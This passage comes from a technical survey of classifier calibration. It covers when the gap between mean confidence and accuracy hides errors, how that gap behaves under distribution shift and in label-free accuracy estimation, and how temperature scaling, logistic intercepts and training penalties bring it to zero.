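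According to the study, the pooled ECE hides an error twice as large, because the ECEs for the four question types average 0.143. That average gives the 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as the 681 questions in the first row. Weighting by the number of questions lowers it to 0.107. So some errors do cancel between question types when the data are pooled, but about half of the reported difference comes from the equal weighting. The first row's gap is also an average, over languages whose gaps range from −0.22 for Japanese to 0.15 for Arabic, although with roughly 27 questions per language, some of that spread must be chance.

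Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a program that monitors an AI agent working on a software task and stops the run once the program's confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. The gap is the program's mean confidence when it stops a run minus its accuracy. It does not measure the agents' own confidence. It covers only the runs that the program stopped, as in the example of a company that accepts only answers above a threshold.

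For predictions of success, the pooled gap over ten agents was 0.0194, but the gap for one of them, gpt-5-mini, was 0.1864. The pooled gap is much smaller mainly because only 235 of the program's 2,465 predictions of success were about gpt-5-mini. The other nine agents combined have a gap of about 0.002, so gpt-5-mini accounts for nearly all of the pooled gap. Underconfidence on other agents cancelled very little of its error. Every score is at least 0.95, so the program can be underconfident by at most 0.05 on any agent.

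Cao found no evidence that such differences are widespread. When the same trained program scored two unfamiliar agents, the median difference between their gaps was 0.018 for predictions of success, after correcting for how often each agent succeeds. The gpt-5-mini error persisted in all nine comparisons that included it. Cao could not confirm the error on a second benchmark, because the program's confidence in success never rose high enough there to stop a run.

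Errors cancel more clearly in agents' stated confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by searching for articles, taking at most six steps per question. At every step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Pooled over all 954 steps, ECE was 0.125, but the gap rose steadily from −0.166 (underconfident) at the first step to 0.320 (overconfident) at the sixth.

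Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so the last figure is rough. Grouping the later steps still gives a gap of 0.286 (95% interval 0.144 to 0.415). The drift looks like the hard-easy effect again. The agent was right in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and in 13% of those that reached six, so a long run is a sign of a hard question. The agent did not lower its confidence enough in response.

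Splitting cases by their correct answer can exaggerate miscalibration. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags too much, has an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items, 0.730 on benign ones and 0.368 overall. The overall figure is close to the midpoint of the other two, so the errors are averaged rather than cancelled. But even a calibrated moderator can have large errors on this test. If it calls every item harmful at 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0 overall, 0.2 on harmful items and 0.8 on benign ones. Splitting by question type or step number avoids this problem, because a user knows these before knowing the answer.

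### Does the gap say less about well-calibrated models?

The results of Michael and colleagues are detailed enough to test this. Leaving out HaluEval, they give confidence, accuracy and ECE for 55 pairs of a model and a question set. In 35 of the pairs, the absolute gap is at least 90% of ECE. Sorting the pairs by ECE shows where the rest are:

| ECE | Pairs | Average ECE | Average absolute gap | Gap as a share of ECE |
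|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 16 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 71% |
| 0.06 to 0.10 | 10 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 85% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 18 | 0.138 | 0.127 | 92% |
| Above 0.20 | 11 | 0.363 | 0.345 | 95% |

The gap captures a smaller share of the calibration error as calibration improves. The difference between ECE and the absolute gap stays between about 0.01 and 0.02 in every row, while ECE shrinks almost tenfold. A poorly calibrated model's errors are mostly a large shift in one direction. Once that shift is gone, the remaining errors are small and have both signs, so they partly cancel in the gap.

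Some of the remaining difference could be noise, since chance errors within bins raise ECE on small question sets. LifeEval largely avoids that problem because its probabilities are known. On LifeEval, the absolute gap makes up 91% of ECE for the six ordinary chat models (average ECE 0.150) and only 47% for the five reasoning models (average ECE 0.037). The pattern is therefore not just noise, although eleven models are a small sample and three of the reasoning models often seem to have drawn on the life tables.

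SciQ is a partial exception. For its eight pairs with an ECE of 0.05 or less, the gap still makes up 82% of ECE. The models get about 96% of these questions right, so overconfidence can offset little of their underconfidence.

In six of the 55 pairs, the gap is less than half of the ECE. Five have an ECE of 0.04 or less, so the gap would hide only a small error. The sixth is Llama-3.1-8B on the SAT questions, with a gap of 0.017 and an ECE of 0.12. Overconfidence contributes about 0.07 to that ECE and underconfidence about 0.05. Chance probably accounts for some of both, since there are only 173 questions, but this is the only pair in the study where a gap near zero would make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated.

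## Does a zero gap hold on new data?

A zero gap usually does not hold on new data that are harder or less familiar. The classifier's accuracy tends to fall further than its confidence, so the gap becomes positive. The source is the labelled data on which researchers checked the classifier, and the target is the data on which people later use it. A distribution shift is any difference between the two.

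It follows from the definition of the gap that

target gap − source gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

where both changes run from source to target. If the source gap is zero, the target gap is zero only when mean confidence moves point for point with accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% but mean confidence only falls from 80% to 75%, the target gap is 0.15.

A zero gap that exists only because errors cancel can disappear even if only the mix of confidence levels changes. The earlier classifier with a zero gap and an ECE of 0.10 gave equal numbers of answers at 0.9 (80% right) and 0.6 (70% right). Suppose those rates hold on the target data, but 80% of the answers there have a confidence of 0.6. The gap is then 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.06. If every answer has a confidence of 0.9, the gap is 0.10. A calibrated classifier would keep its zero gap in both cases,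 because its accuracy matches its confidence at both levels.

Calibration on the source doesn't ensure a zero gap on the target if accuracy at a given confidence level changes. The earlier classifier with a constant confidence of 0.8 was calibrated on an equal mix of law questions (90% right) and medical ones (70% right). If 80% of the target questions are medical, its accuracy falls to 0.74 while its confidence stays at 0.8, a gap of 0.06.

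### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels for new data are often slow or expensive to get. A radar operator, for example, may never learn whether an echo came from a real object. If a zero gap held on new data, nobody would need labels to find a classifier's accuracy there, because it would equal the mean confidence. The simplest method, average confidence, relies on this:

estimated accuracy = target mean confidence

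The target gap is the estimate minus the true accuracy, so every test of this method also tests whether the gap stays near zero.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences, which assumes that the gap is constant but not that it is zero:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source mean confidence − target mean confidence)

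The right-hand side equals the target mean confidence minus the source gap, so the error of the estimate is the target gap minus the source gap. In a second version, Guillory and colleagues corrupted labelled images in various ways and, for each model, fitted a regression line to predict the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence.

Average thresholded confidence, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts cases instead of averaging their confidences. It has two steps:

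1. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source cases with confidence below t equals the source error rate.
2. Estimated accuracy = share of target cases with confidence of at least t.

Confidence can be replaced by another score, such as negative entropy, Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which uses the probabilities of all the classes.

Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80% on the source data. On the target data, its mean confidence is 75%, and 35% of the cases fall below the threshold t. Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 75%, the difference of confidences gives 70%, and thresholding gives 65%.

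The last two methods adjust the confidences so that the source gap is zero. The difference of confidences subtracts the source gap from every confidence, and thresholding turns every confidence into 1 or 0. Both methods then assume that the adjusted confidences also have a zero gap on the target.

### The ImageNet results of 2021 to 2023

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their natural shifts included video frames, sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. They also used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs collected to fool ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate of accuracy.

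| Estimate | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unchanged | 0.23 | 0.865 |
| Average confidence | 0.092 | 0.476 |
| Difference of confidences, constant gap | 0.072 | 0.474 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 0.050 | 0.389 |

The row for average confidence gives the average absolute gap on the target. On ImageNet-A, the models got so few photographs right that all the gaps must have been positive. The difference between the second and third rows is therefore the models' average gap on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The average gap rose from only 0.002 on these source photographs to nearly 0.5 on the target.

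Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison on more kinds of data. They also tried temperature scaling on the source first, which divides all of a classifier's logits by one number to improve its calibration. These are the average absolute errors in percentage points, with negative entropy as the score for thresholding:

| Target data | Average confidence, unscaled | Average confidence, scaled | Difference of confidences, scaled | Thresholding, scaled |
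|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Entity-13, familiar subtypes | 25.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 38.3 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Entity-13 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet photographs into broad categories. The new subtypes belong to those categories but did not appear in training.

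Temperature scaling on the source makes the target gap much smaller but doesn't remove it. It also makes the first two methods almost identical, as the formulas imply when the source gap is small. Thresholding was the most accurate method in every row, and it was accurate enough to be useful on natural ImageNet shifts. But it was still off by 18 points on the new subtypes of Nonliving-26, and a user without labels would have had no warning.

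The direction of the errors matters too, because overestimating accuracy can lead someone to use a bad classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested the methods on 11 image datasets after temperature scaling on the source. Average confidence overestimated accuracy (a positive target gap) in 88% of the shifts. Thresholding overestimated it in 70%, and the overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. These figures exclude models trained to give source and target data similar internal representations. For those models, average confidence was too high in 98% of the shifts.

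Rosenfeld and Garg suggest computing an upper limit on the error rate instead of an estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original one on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. Then

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + a margin for sampling error

The limit holds with high probability if the true labels don't depart from the classifier's answers more than the critic does, as measured by the term in parentheses. In the main version, it held for 99% of the shifts, but it was conservative, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for thresholding.

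Other researchers estimate accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, without using confidence. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, build on a finding that, for many shifts, models' target accuracy plotted against their source accuracy forms a straight line when both are on a suitable scale. The agreement rates of pairs of models follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy. The pattern does not hold for some shifts. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to small pictures, models with source accuracies of 92% to 95% had target accuracies from 10% to 50%. Adapting the models to the unlabelled noisy pictures restored the line and cut the average error of the estimates from 12.0 to 2.3 points, but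 these estimates apply to the adapted models.

### Newer methods and medical images

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why average confidence overestimates the accuracy of radar detectors when the background echoes change. Average confidence ignores which classes the detector chooses, so it doesn't reveal when a detector wrongly reports objects everywhere with high confidence. The paper's method estimates error as the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the detector's outputs to match the class proportions in the training data. Suppose half of the training echoes contained an object, but the detector reports an object in 80% of new echoes and none in the rest, always with certainty. The method would estimate an error of 30%, while average confidence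 would give an estimate of zero.

In experiments on measured radar data, this method beat the existing methods that need no labels. But it depends on the class proportions staying the same. If 80% of the new echoes really contained an object, a perfect detector would also get an estimated error of 30%.

A second model with broader training can serve as an outside reference for the classifier. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to resemble the classifier's, average the two with more weight on the more confident model, and measure how well the classifier agrees with the result. A threshold from labelled source data turns this agreement into an estimated error rate. Across 18 test settings, the estimates were off by 6.53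 points on average, only a small improvement on the 6.72 of the best earlier method. With SigLIP as the outside model instead, the error was 7.32.

Correcting each class separately has helped more. In medical data, one class is often far more common than the others, and classifiers tend to be overconfident when they choose it and underconfident when they choose a rare one. A single correction can bring the overall gap to zero while leaving both errors in place. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore compute a separate source gap for each class j:

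dⱼ = mean confidence − accuracy, over the source cases where the classifier chose class j

adjusted confidence = confidence − dⱼ, where j is the chosen class

Temperature scaling and thresholding were also adapted to use one temperature or threshold per class. The average error in estimated accuracy fell from 10.4 to 9.8 percentage points for the difference of confidences, and from 4.5 to 2.9 for thresholding after temperature scaling. These averages include two sets of everyday pictures as well as skin lesion images from seven outside collections, so they are not purely medical results.

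The gains were larger when models outlined organs or lesions in scans. Most of a scan is background that the model classifies easily, so a single correction mostly fits the background. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues estimated the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. Separate corrections reduced the average error of these estimates from 12.9 to 4.7 points for heart scans, and from 15.4 to 4.7 for three-dimensional scans of the prostate and brain.

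Class-specific corrections can still fail when the mix of classes changes drastically. On a test set containing only the two rarest of ten classes, they reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Every prediction of one of the eight missing classes was wrong, even if the classifier had usually been right when it predicted that class on the source data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed the method for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or hospital. They call the transfer of the correction "an assumption, not a guarantee", and for more severe shifts they recommend checking it on a small labelled sample of the target data.

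### Why no method can work without assumptions

Afrin and Shihab prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target data can't guarantee calibration on the target. Their proof compares two possible targets in which every case has the same input and the same score, but 1/4 of the answers are correct in one target and 3/4 in the other.

The unlabelled data are identical in A and B, so any procedure must return the same probability q for both. Its errors are |q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|, which add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 1/4 on both targets. If the true rates were 0 and 1 instead, the smallest possible worst-case error would be 1/2. Since all the cases share one score, the error is also the absolute gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers. So no such procedure can guarantee a small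 gap or a good estimate of accuracy.

Garg and colleagues show that the same source data and unlabelled target data can also imply different accuracies under two common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the probability that each answer is correct given the input stays the same. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs given the correct answer stays the same.

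Suppose half of the patients in the source data are sick, and a certain finding is present in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model predicts "sick" with confidence 0.75 when the finding is present and "healthy" with confidence 0.875 when it is absent. On the source data, the model is calibrated and 80% accurate. In the target data, 36% of patients have the finding.

| What stays the same | Share of target patients who are sick | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
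|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of sickness with and without the finding (covariate shift) | 35% | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| How often sick and healthy patients have the finding (label shift) | 10% | 83% | 72% | 0.11 |

The model's outputs are the same in both rows, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is still zero. Determining which row applies requires labels or outside knowledge, such as how common the disease is in the new hospital. Garg and colleagues prove the general rule that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on the new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and correct answers in that data.

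*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about classifiers that return a set of possible answers. When the shift is unrestricted, source labels and unlabelled target inputs do not provide enough information to build useful sets, but a labelled sample from the target does.

### Language-model judges on new tasks

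Afrin and Shihab also tested how well corrections carry over between tasks. Thirteen language models judged answers from eight domains, including school mathematics, programming and summarization. For each judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections to its scores in one domain and tested them in another. With two different models writing the answers, this gave 1,176 transfers.

They wanted to know whether the "accuracy gap" predicts when a correction will fail. Their accuracy gap is not the confidence-accuracy gap. It is the absolute difference between the share of correct answers in the source domain and the share in the target domain, and the judge's confidence plays no part in it. Their Corollary 3 connects the two:

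target calibration error ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in mean score| − |source gap|

The source gap is again a fixed-class gap, measured after the correction. The corollary follows from the equation for the change in the gap, because calibration error is never smaller than the absolute gap. If the source gap is zero, accuracy falls by 20 points and the mean score falls by 5, the calibration error on the target is at least 0.15. If the mean score also falls by 20 points, the corollary's lower bound is zero, which is uninformative. An accuracy gap of zero also doesn't show that a correction works, because a judge's scores can become reversed without any change in accuracy.

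One of the corrections was Platt scaling, which turns a score s into

σ(a · logit(s) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The analyst fits a and b to labelled data, and Afrin and Shihab required a ≥ 0. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T, where T is the temperature.

Across the 448 transfers in the main experiment, the accuracy gap correlated at 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers, so the gap is at best a weak predictor of that change. The Brier score of the judge's uncorrected scores on 16 labelled target answers predicted the change better on both sets of answers.

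Afrin and Shihab call a correction harmful if it worsens the Brier score on the target. The table gives the share of transfers in which each correction was harmful.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Harm rate, first answer-writer | Harm rate, second answer-writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source | 0.13 | 0.08 |
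| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Target labels most clearly benefit Platt scaling, cutting its harm rate from 0.34 with source labels to 0.12. Temperature scaling already has a harm rate of 0.13 with source labels. With target labels the rate is 0.09, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.24. Afrin and Shihab emphasize the contrast between Platt scaling with source labels (0.34) and temperature scaling with target labels (0.09), but this comparison changes both the method and the labels.

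Platt scaling probably transfers badly because of the parameter b. Fitting b makes the mean corrected score equal the source accuracy, so the source gap is zero, but the target may have a different accuracy. In about a fifth of the source fits, a was almost zero, so every answer got nearly the same corrected score. The mean score then hardly changes from source to target, so the target gap is roughly the source accuracy minus the target accuracy, and its absolute value nearly equals Afrin and Shihab's accuracy gap.

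Giving more weight to source cases that resemble the target did not help between the real domains, where the Brier score was 0.362 with or without the weights. A simple text classifier could usually separate the source questions from the target questions perfectly, so hardly any source cases resembled the target. In theory the weighting corrects for covariate shift, and in a simulated shift it reduced the Brier score after Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256.

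Afrin and Shihab base their test for rejecting corrections on Corollary 3. With up to 16 target labels, the test rejected no corrections. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, it rejected only 13% of the corrections that exceeded the allowed error. They recommend using scarce target labels to fit a new correction instead.

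## How easily can the gap be brought to zero?

Changing one number in a classifier is usually enough to bring its gap to zero, because a zero gap requires satisfying only one equation. Adding the same amount to every logit, or dividing every logit by the same amount, can work. Either change can close the gap without making any individual confidence trustworthy. Some common models have a zero fixed-class gap on their training data without anyone aiming for it.

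### The intercept in logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability of an event from the features x₁ … x_d of a case:

pᵢ = σ(b + w₁xᵢ₁ + … + w_d xᵢ_d), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training chooses the intercept b and the weights w₁ … w_d that minimise the average log loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

For one case, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to b is p(1 − p). Their product is p − y. Averaging over all cases gives

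∂L/∂b = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = fixed-class gap

At the minimum this derivative is zero, so the fixed-class gap on the training data is zero too. If the average prediction were too high, lowering b would still reduce the loss.

The features don't have to be useful for this argument to hold. A model trained on random numbers also has a zero fixed-class gap, and so does a model with no features, which predicts the event rate for everyone. A penalty on large weights doesn't change the result if it doesn't apply to b. Repeating the calculation for a weight instead of b shows that the gap is also zero within any group that has its own yes-or-no feature. This is multiaccuracy on the training data, and Casacuberta and colleagues warn that such a model is unlikely to be calibrated without further work.

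Wüthrich credits the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn and calls the insurers' version of this condition the balance property. That result depends on pairing the loss with the right curve. If another S-shaped curve replaces σ, the derivative multiplies each error p − y by a factor that varies with the prediction, so the plain average of the errors is generally not zero. Insurers usually correct this by shifting the intercept after training until the predicted and actual totals agree. For probabilities, this always works when the event occurs in some cases but not all, because the average prediction rises continuously from 0 to 1 as b increases. Wüthrich proves that imposing the balance condition during fitting gives more precise estimates in large samples than shifting the intercept afterwards.

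### Class biases in a softmax model

The last layer of a neural network usually adds a separate bias to the logit of each class. The derivative of the average log loss with respect to the bias of class k is the mean predicted probability of class k minus the share of cases in that class, which is the fixed-class gap for class k. These derivatives are zero at any local minimum of the loss, so every fixed-class gap on the training data is zero there. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) derive this condition for image networks in *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses*.

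This result no longer holds when the loss gives some classes more weight than others. Suppose one class is ten times as common as the other, and a developer weights each class by the inverse of its size. Under the condition derived by Li and colleagues, the rare class's average probability in common cases then equals its average shortfall from 1 in rare cases. If that probability averages 0.8 in rare cases, it must average 0.2 in common ones. The average over all cases is (0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 11 ≈ 0.25, but the rare class makes up only 0.09 of the data, so its fixed-class gap is 0.16.

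The chosen-answer gap can remain even with equal weights. Case A predicted 0.9 and 0.1 where the true rates were 0.7 and 0.3. Changing the biases cannot reduce its log loss, yet its chosen-answer gap is 0.2. Training the model's weights as well would correct case A, but it does not always remove the chosen-answer gap. The earlier model that predicted risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, where the true rates were 15%, 45% and 95%, has the best possible intercept and slope. Its chosen-answer gap is still 0.025 if a prediction of 50% counts as "event".

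These conditions also hold only on the training data. Guo and colleagues explain that when a large network already classifies almost every training image correctly, raising its confidence still lowers the training loss. The training gap stays small because confidence and accuracy are both close to 1. Accuracy is lower on new images. Their 110-layer ResNet misclassified 27.8% of the CIFAR-100 test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165.

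### The zero-gap temperature

For the chosen-answer gap, the number to change is the temperature T, which divides every logit. Let mⱼ be the logit of the chosen answer minus the logit of answer j. The confidence at temperature T is

c(T) = 1 / Σ exp(−mⱼ / T), summed over all K answers

The chosen answer has m = 0, so it contributes 1 to the sum at every T. Raising T increases the other terms, so confidence falls. As T approaches 0, those terms approach 0 and confidence approaches 1, unless two answers tie for the highest logit. As T grows, all K terms approach 1 and confidence approaches 1/K. Accuracy doesn't change, because the same answer still has the highest logit after dividing by T.

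Mean confidence therefore falls continuously from 1 to 1/K as the temperature rises, so any classifier whose accuracy is strictly between 1/K (the rate for random guessing) and 1 has exactly one temperature that makes its gap zero. This is true even if its high-confidence answers are right less often than its low-confidence ones.

*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this temperature to calibrate a classifier. They measure accuracy on labelled data kept out of training, then search for the temperature at which mean confidence equals that accuracy. They say that confidence falls to zero at high temperatures, but it falls only to 1/K, so the method has no solution for a classifier that does worse than guessing.

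Bringing the gap to zero may achieve little, as a small example shows. A classifier chooses between two answers on two equally large groups of cases. In the first group, the chosen answer's logit is 4 higher than the other's, and 80% of the answers are right. In the second, it is 1 higher, and 70% are right. Overall accuracy is 75%.

| Temperature | Confidence, first group | Confidence, second group | Gap | ECE |
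|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 2.02 (zero gap) | 0.879 | 0.621 | 0 | 0.079 |
| 2.57 (lowest log loss) | 0.826 | 0.596 | −0.039 | 0.065 |
| 2.89 (lowest ECE) | 0.800 | 0.586 | −0.057 | 0.057 |

Before temperature scaling, the classifier is overconfident in both groups. At a temperature of 2.02 the gap is zero, but the classifier is still overconfident by 0.079 in the first group and now underconfident by 0.079 in the second. ECE has fallen by only about a quarter. The first group needs a temperature of 2.89 and the second needs 1.18, so no single temperature can calibrate both. ECE is lowest at a temperature where the classifier is underconfident by almost six points on average.

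### What ordinary temperature scaling matches

Temperature scaling normally chooses T by minimising log loss, which leads to a different equation. Guo and colleagues show that at the best temperature

Σᵢ (logit of the correct class) = Σᵢ Σₖ (probability of class k) × (logit of class k)

where the sums over i run over the labelled cases. The average logit of the correct class must equal the average logit weighted by the classifier's own probabilities. The equation matches logits, and it does not require mean confidence to equal accuracy.

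With two possible answers it simplifies to

Σᵢ mᵢ (cᵢ − aᵢ) = 0

where mᵢ is the chosen answer's lead in logits. This is the formula for a zero gap with each error weighted by that lead. In terms of bets, the buyer breaks even with a stake of mᵢ on each answer instead of the same stake on all of them. In the example, an error in the first group counts four times as much as one in the second. The log-loss temperature of 2.57 therefore leaves the first group overconfident by 0.026 and the second underconfident by about four times that amount, 0.104.

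In practice the two temperatures are often close. Clarté and colleagues compared them on eight combinations of an image network and a dataset, and they never differed by more than about 9%. Four of the results:

| Network and data | ECE before | ECE, log-loss temperature | ECE, zero-gap temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, house-number digits | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
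| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| RepVGG-A2, CIFAR-100 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

For the second and third networks, bringing the gap to zero removed most of the ECE, as expected when nearly all the errors have the same sign. RepVGG-A2 is closer to the worked example. If its gap was also near zero on the test images, it still had roughly 2.2 points each of overconfidence and underconfidence.

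Clarté and colleagues don't know why the log-loss and zero-gap temperatures are so close on real data. In simulations with logistic regression, the two were nearly the same when the labels followed a logistic curve. When the labels followed a step function, the temperatures differed by up to about 30%, and the zero-gap temperature gave the lower ECE. In one simulation, ECE fell from 2.1% to 1.2% with the log-loss temperature and to 1.0% with the zero-gap temperature.

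### Penalising the gap during training

Some researchers have tried to reduce the gap during training. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, add a penalty called DCA, for "difference between confidence and accuracy":

loss = log loss + β · |accuracy − mean confidence|

The developer chooses β, which sets the penalty's strength. Networks update their weights after each mini-batch, a small random group of training examples, so the penalty uses the gap in the current mini-batch. Recomputing the gap over the whole training set after every update would be far too slow. A single image is not enough either, because it has only one confidence and one right-or-wrong outcome. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (*Average Calibration Losses* (2025)) calls this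 a significant limitation of such penalties in image classification.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so training can reduce the penalty only through the confidences. If a batch is overconfident, the penalty pushes every confidence in it down by the same amount, whether the answer is right or wrong. Over many batches, however, the penalty treats individual answers somewhat differently. A confident wrong answer makes its batch's gap more likely to be positive, so the penalty lowers that confidence more often than it raises it. This effect is weaker in larger batches, where each answer has less influence on the gap.

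Liang and colleagues tested DCA on four sets of medical images with four networks each. DCA lowered average ECE from 0.101 to 0.035, compared with 0.043 for temperature scaling, and hardly changed average accuracy. But on DDSM, a set of mammograms, temperature scaling had the lower ECE for three of the four networks. On Kather 5000, a set of tissue images, DCA raised the average error in the worst confidence bin from 0.27 to 0.54, though this figure is noisy because a single bin can contain few images.

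Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, replaced DCA with a class-by-class penalty, MDCA:

MDCA = (1/K) Σⱼ |mean predicted probability of class j − share of class j in the mini-batch|

MDCA, short for "multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy", is the average absolute fixed-class gap in the batch. Despite its name, it doesn't use accuracy, so it avoids the problem of accuracy changing in jumps. It doesn't directly target the chosen-answer gap, and would be close to zero on a large batch from case A. The class biases already bring the fixed-class gaps to zero over the whole training set, so any benefit from MDCA at that point must come from using small batches. In a test on CIFAR-10, batches of 64 or 128 images worked best. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results with larger batches to a general weakness of large-batch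 training.

MDCA worked best with focal loss, a variant of log loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently and correctly. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, adding MDCA reduced ECE from 2.29% to 0.72% with focal loss, but only from 9.32% to 8.95% with ordinary log loss. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of online posts sorted by topic, MDCA raised ECE with all three losses tested.

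In the same experiments, ECE was higher with DCA than with log loss alone in five of nine combinations of network and dataset. One of these was a 50-layer ResNet on Mendeley V2, a medical dataset. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found that DCA raised ECE from 4.8% to 8.3%, whereas Liang and colleagues had found that it cut ECE from 14.8% to 2.9% for the same network and dataset. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the effect of DCA seems to depend heavily on the training set-up.

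In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022), Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report that DCA sometimes fails to converge and can reduce accuracy. They blame the absolute value, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and replace it with the Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. This makes training smoother, but it still minimizes the gap in a mini-batch.

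A later test found little benefit from either penalty. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. They used federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and share only the updates. They tried four methods that learn a short text prompt and leave the rest of the model unchanged. On CIFAR-10, these methods had ECEs between 4.6% and 6.0%. DCA changed the ECEs by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points, and MDCA changed them by no more than about 0.2 in either direction. Adding small trainable layers inside CLIP instead gave an ECE of 3.0% without any penalty. Singha and colleagues compute ECE separately for each participant and average the results, so part of the ECE probably comes from chance errors in small samples, which no penalty could remove.

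### The gap as a target

Bringing the gap to zero can improve a classifier whose calibration errors mostly have the same sign, such as the overconfident image networks that Clarté and colleagues corrected. It doesn't help when the errors already cancel. The earlier classifier with an ECE of 0.10 already has a zero gap at a temperature of 1, so the method leaves it unchanged.

Laya, the small model for business decisions, has a small pooled gap because it is overconfident on some types of question and underconfident on others, and these errors largely cancel. A temperature chosen to bring the gap to zero would therefore probably make only a small correction. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* instead chose a single temperature by minimising log loss, and this raised the model's ECE. That temperature was 2.43, a compromise between the 4.20 that suits questions with many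 options and the 0.75 that suits the most common type. A separate temperature for each type reduced pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.039.

Once someone has adjusted a classifier to have a zero gap on some data, the zero on those data is no longer evidence about the classifier, because the adjustment would produce it whether the confidences were good or bad. The gap on fresh data can show whether the adjustment carries over, but not whether the individual confidences are right.

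Other calibration measures are also easy to satisfy. Chidambaram and Ge showed with mean replacement that a constant confidence also brings ECE close to zero. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) makes the broader point that, under every previously known calibration measure, always predicting the overall event rate scores at least as well as reporting the true probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events ten different probabilities, all of them correct. Each level has only one outcome, so the measured ECE is large by chance. A forecaster who predicts the overall rate for all ten events has a single level and an ECE near zero.

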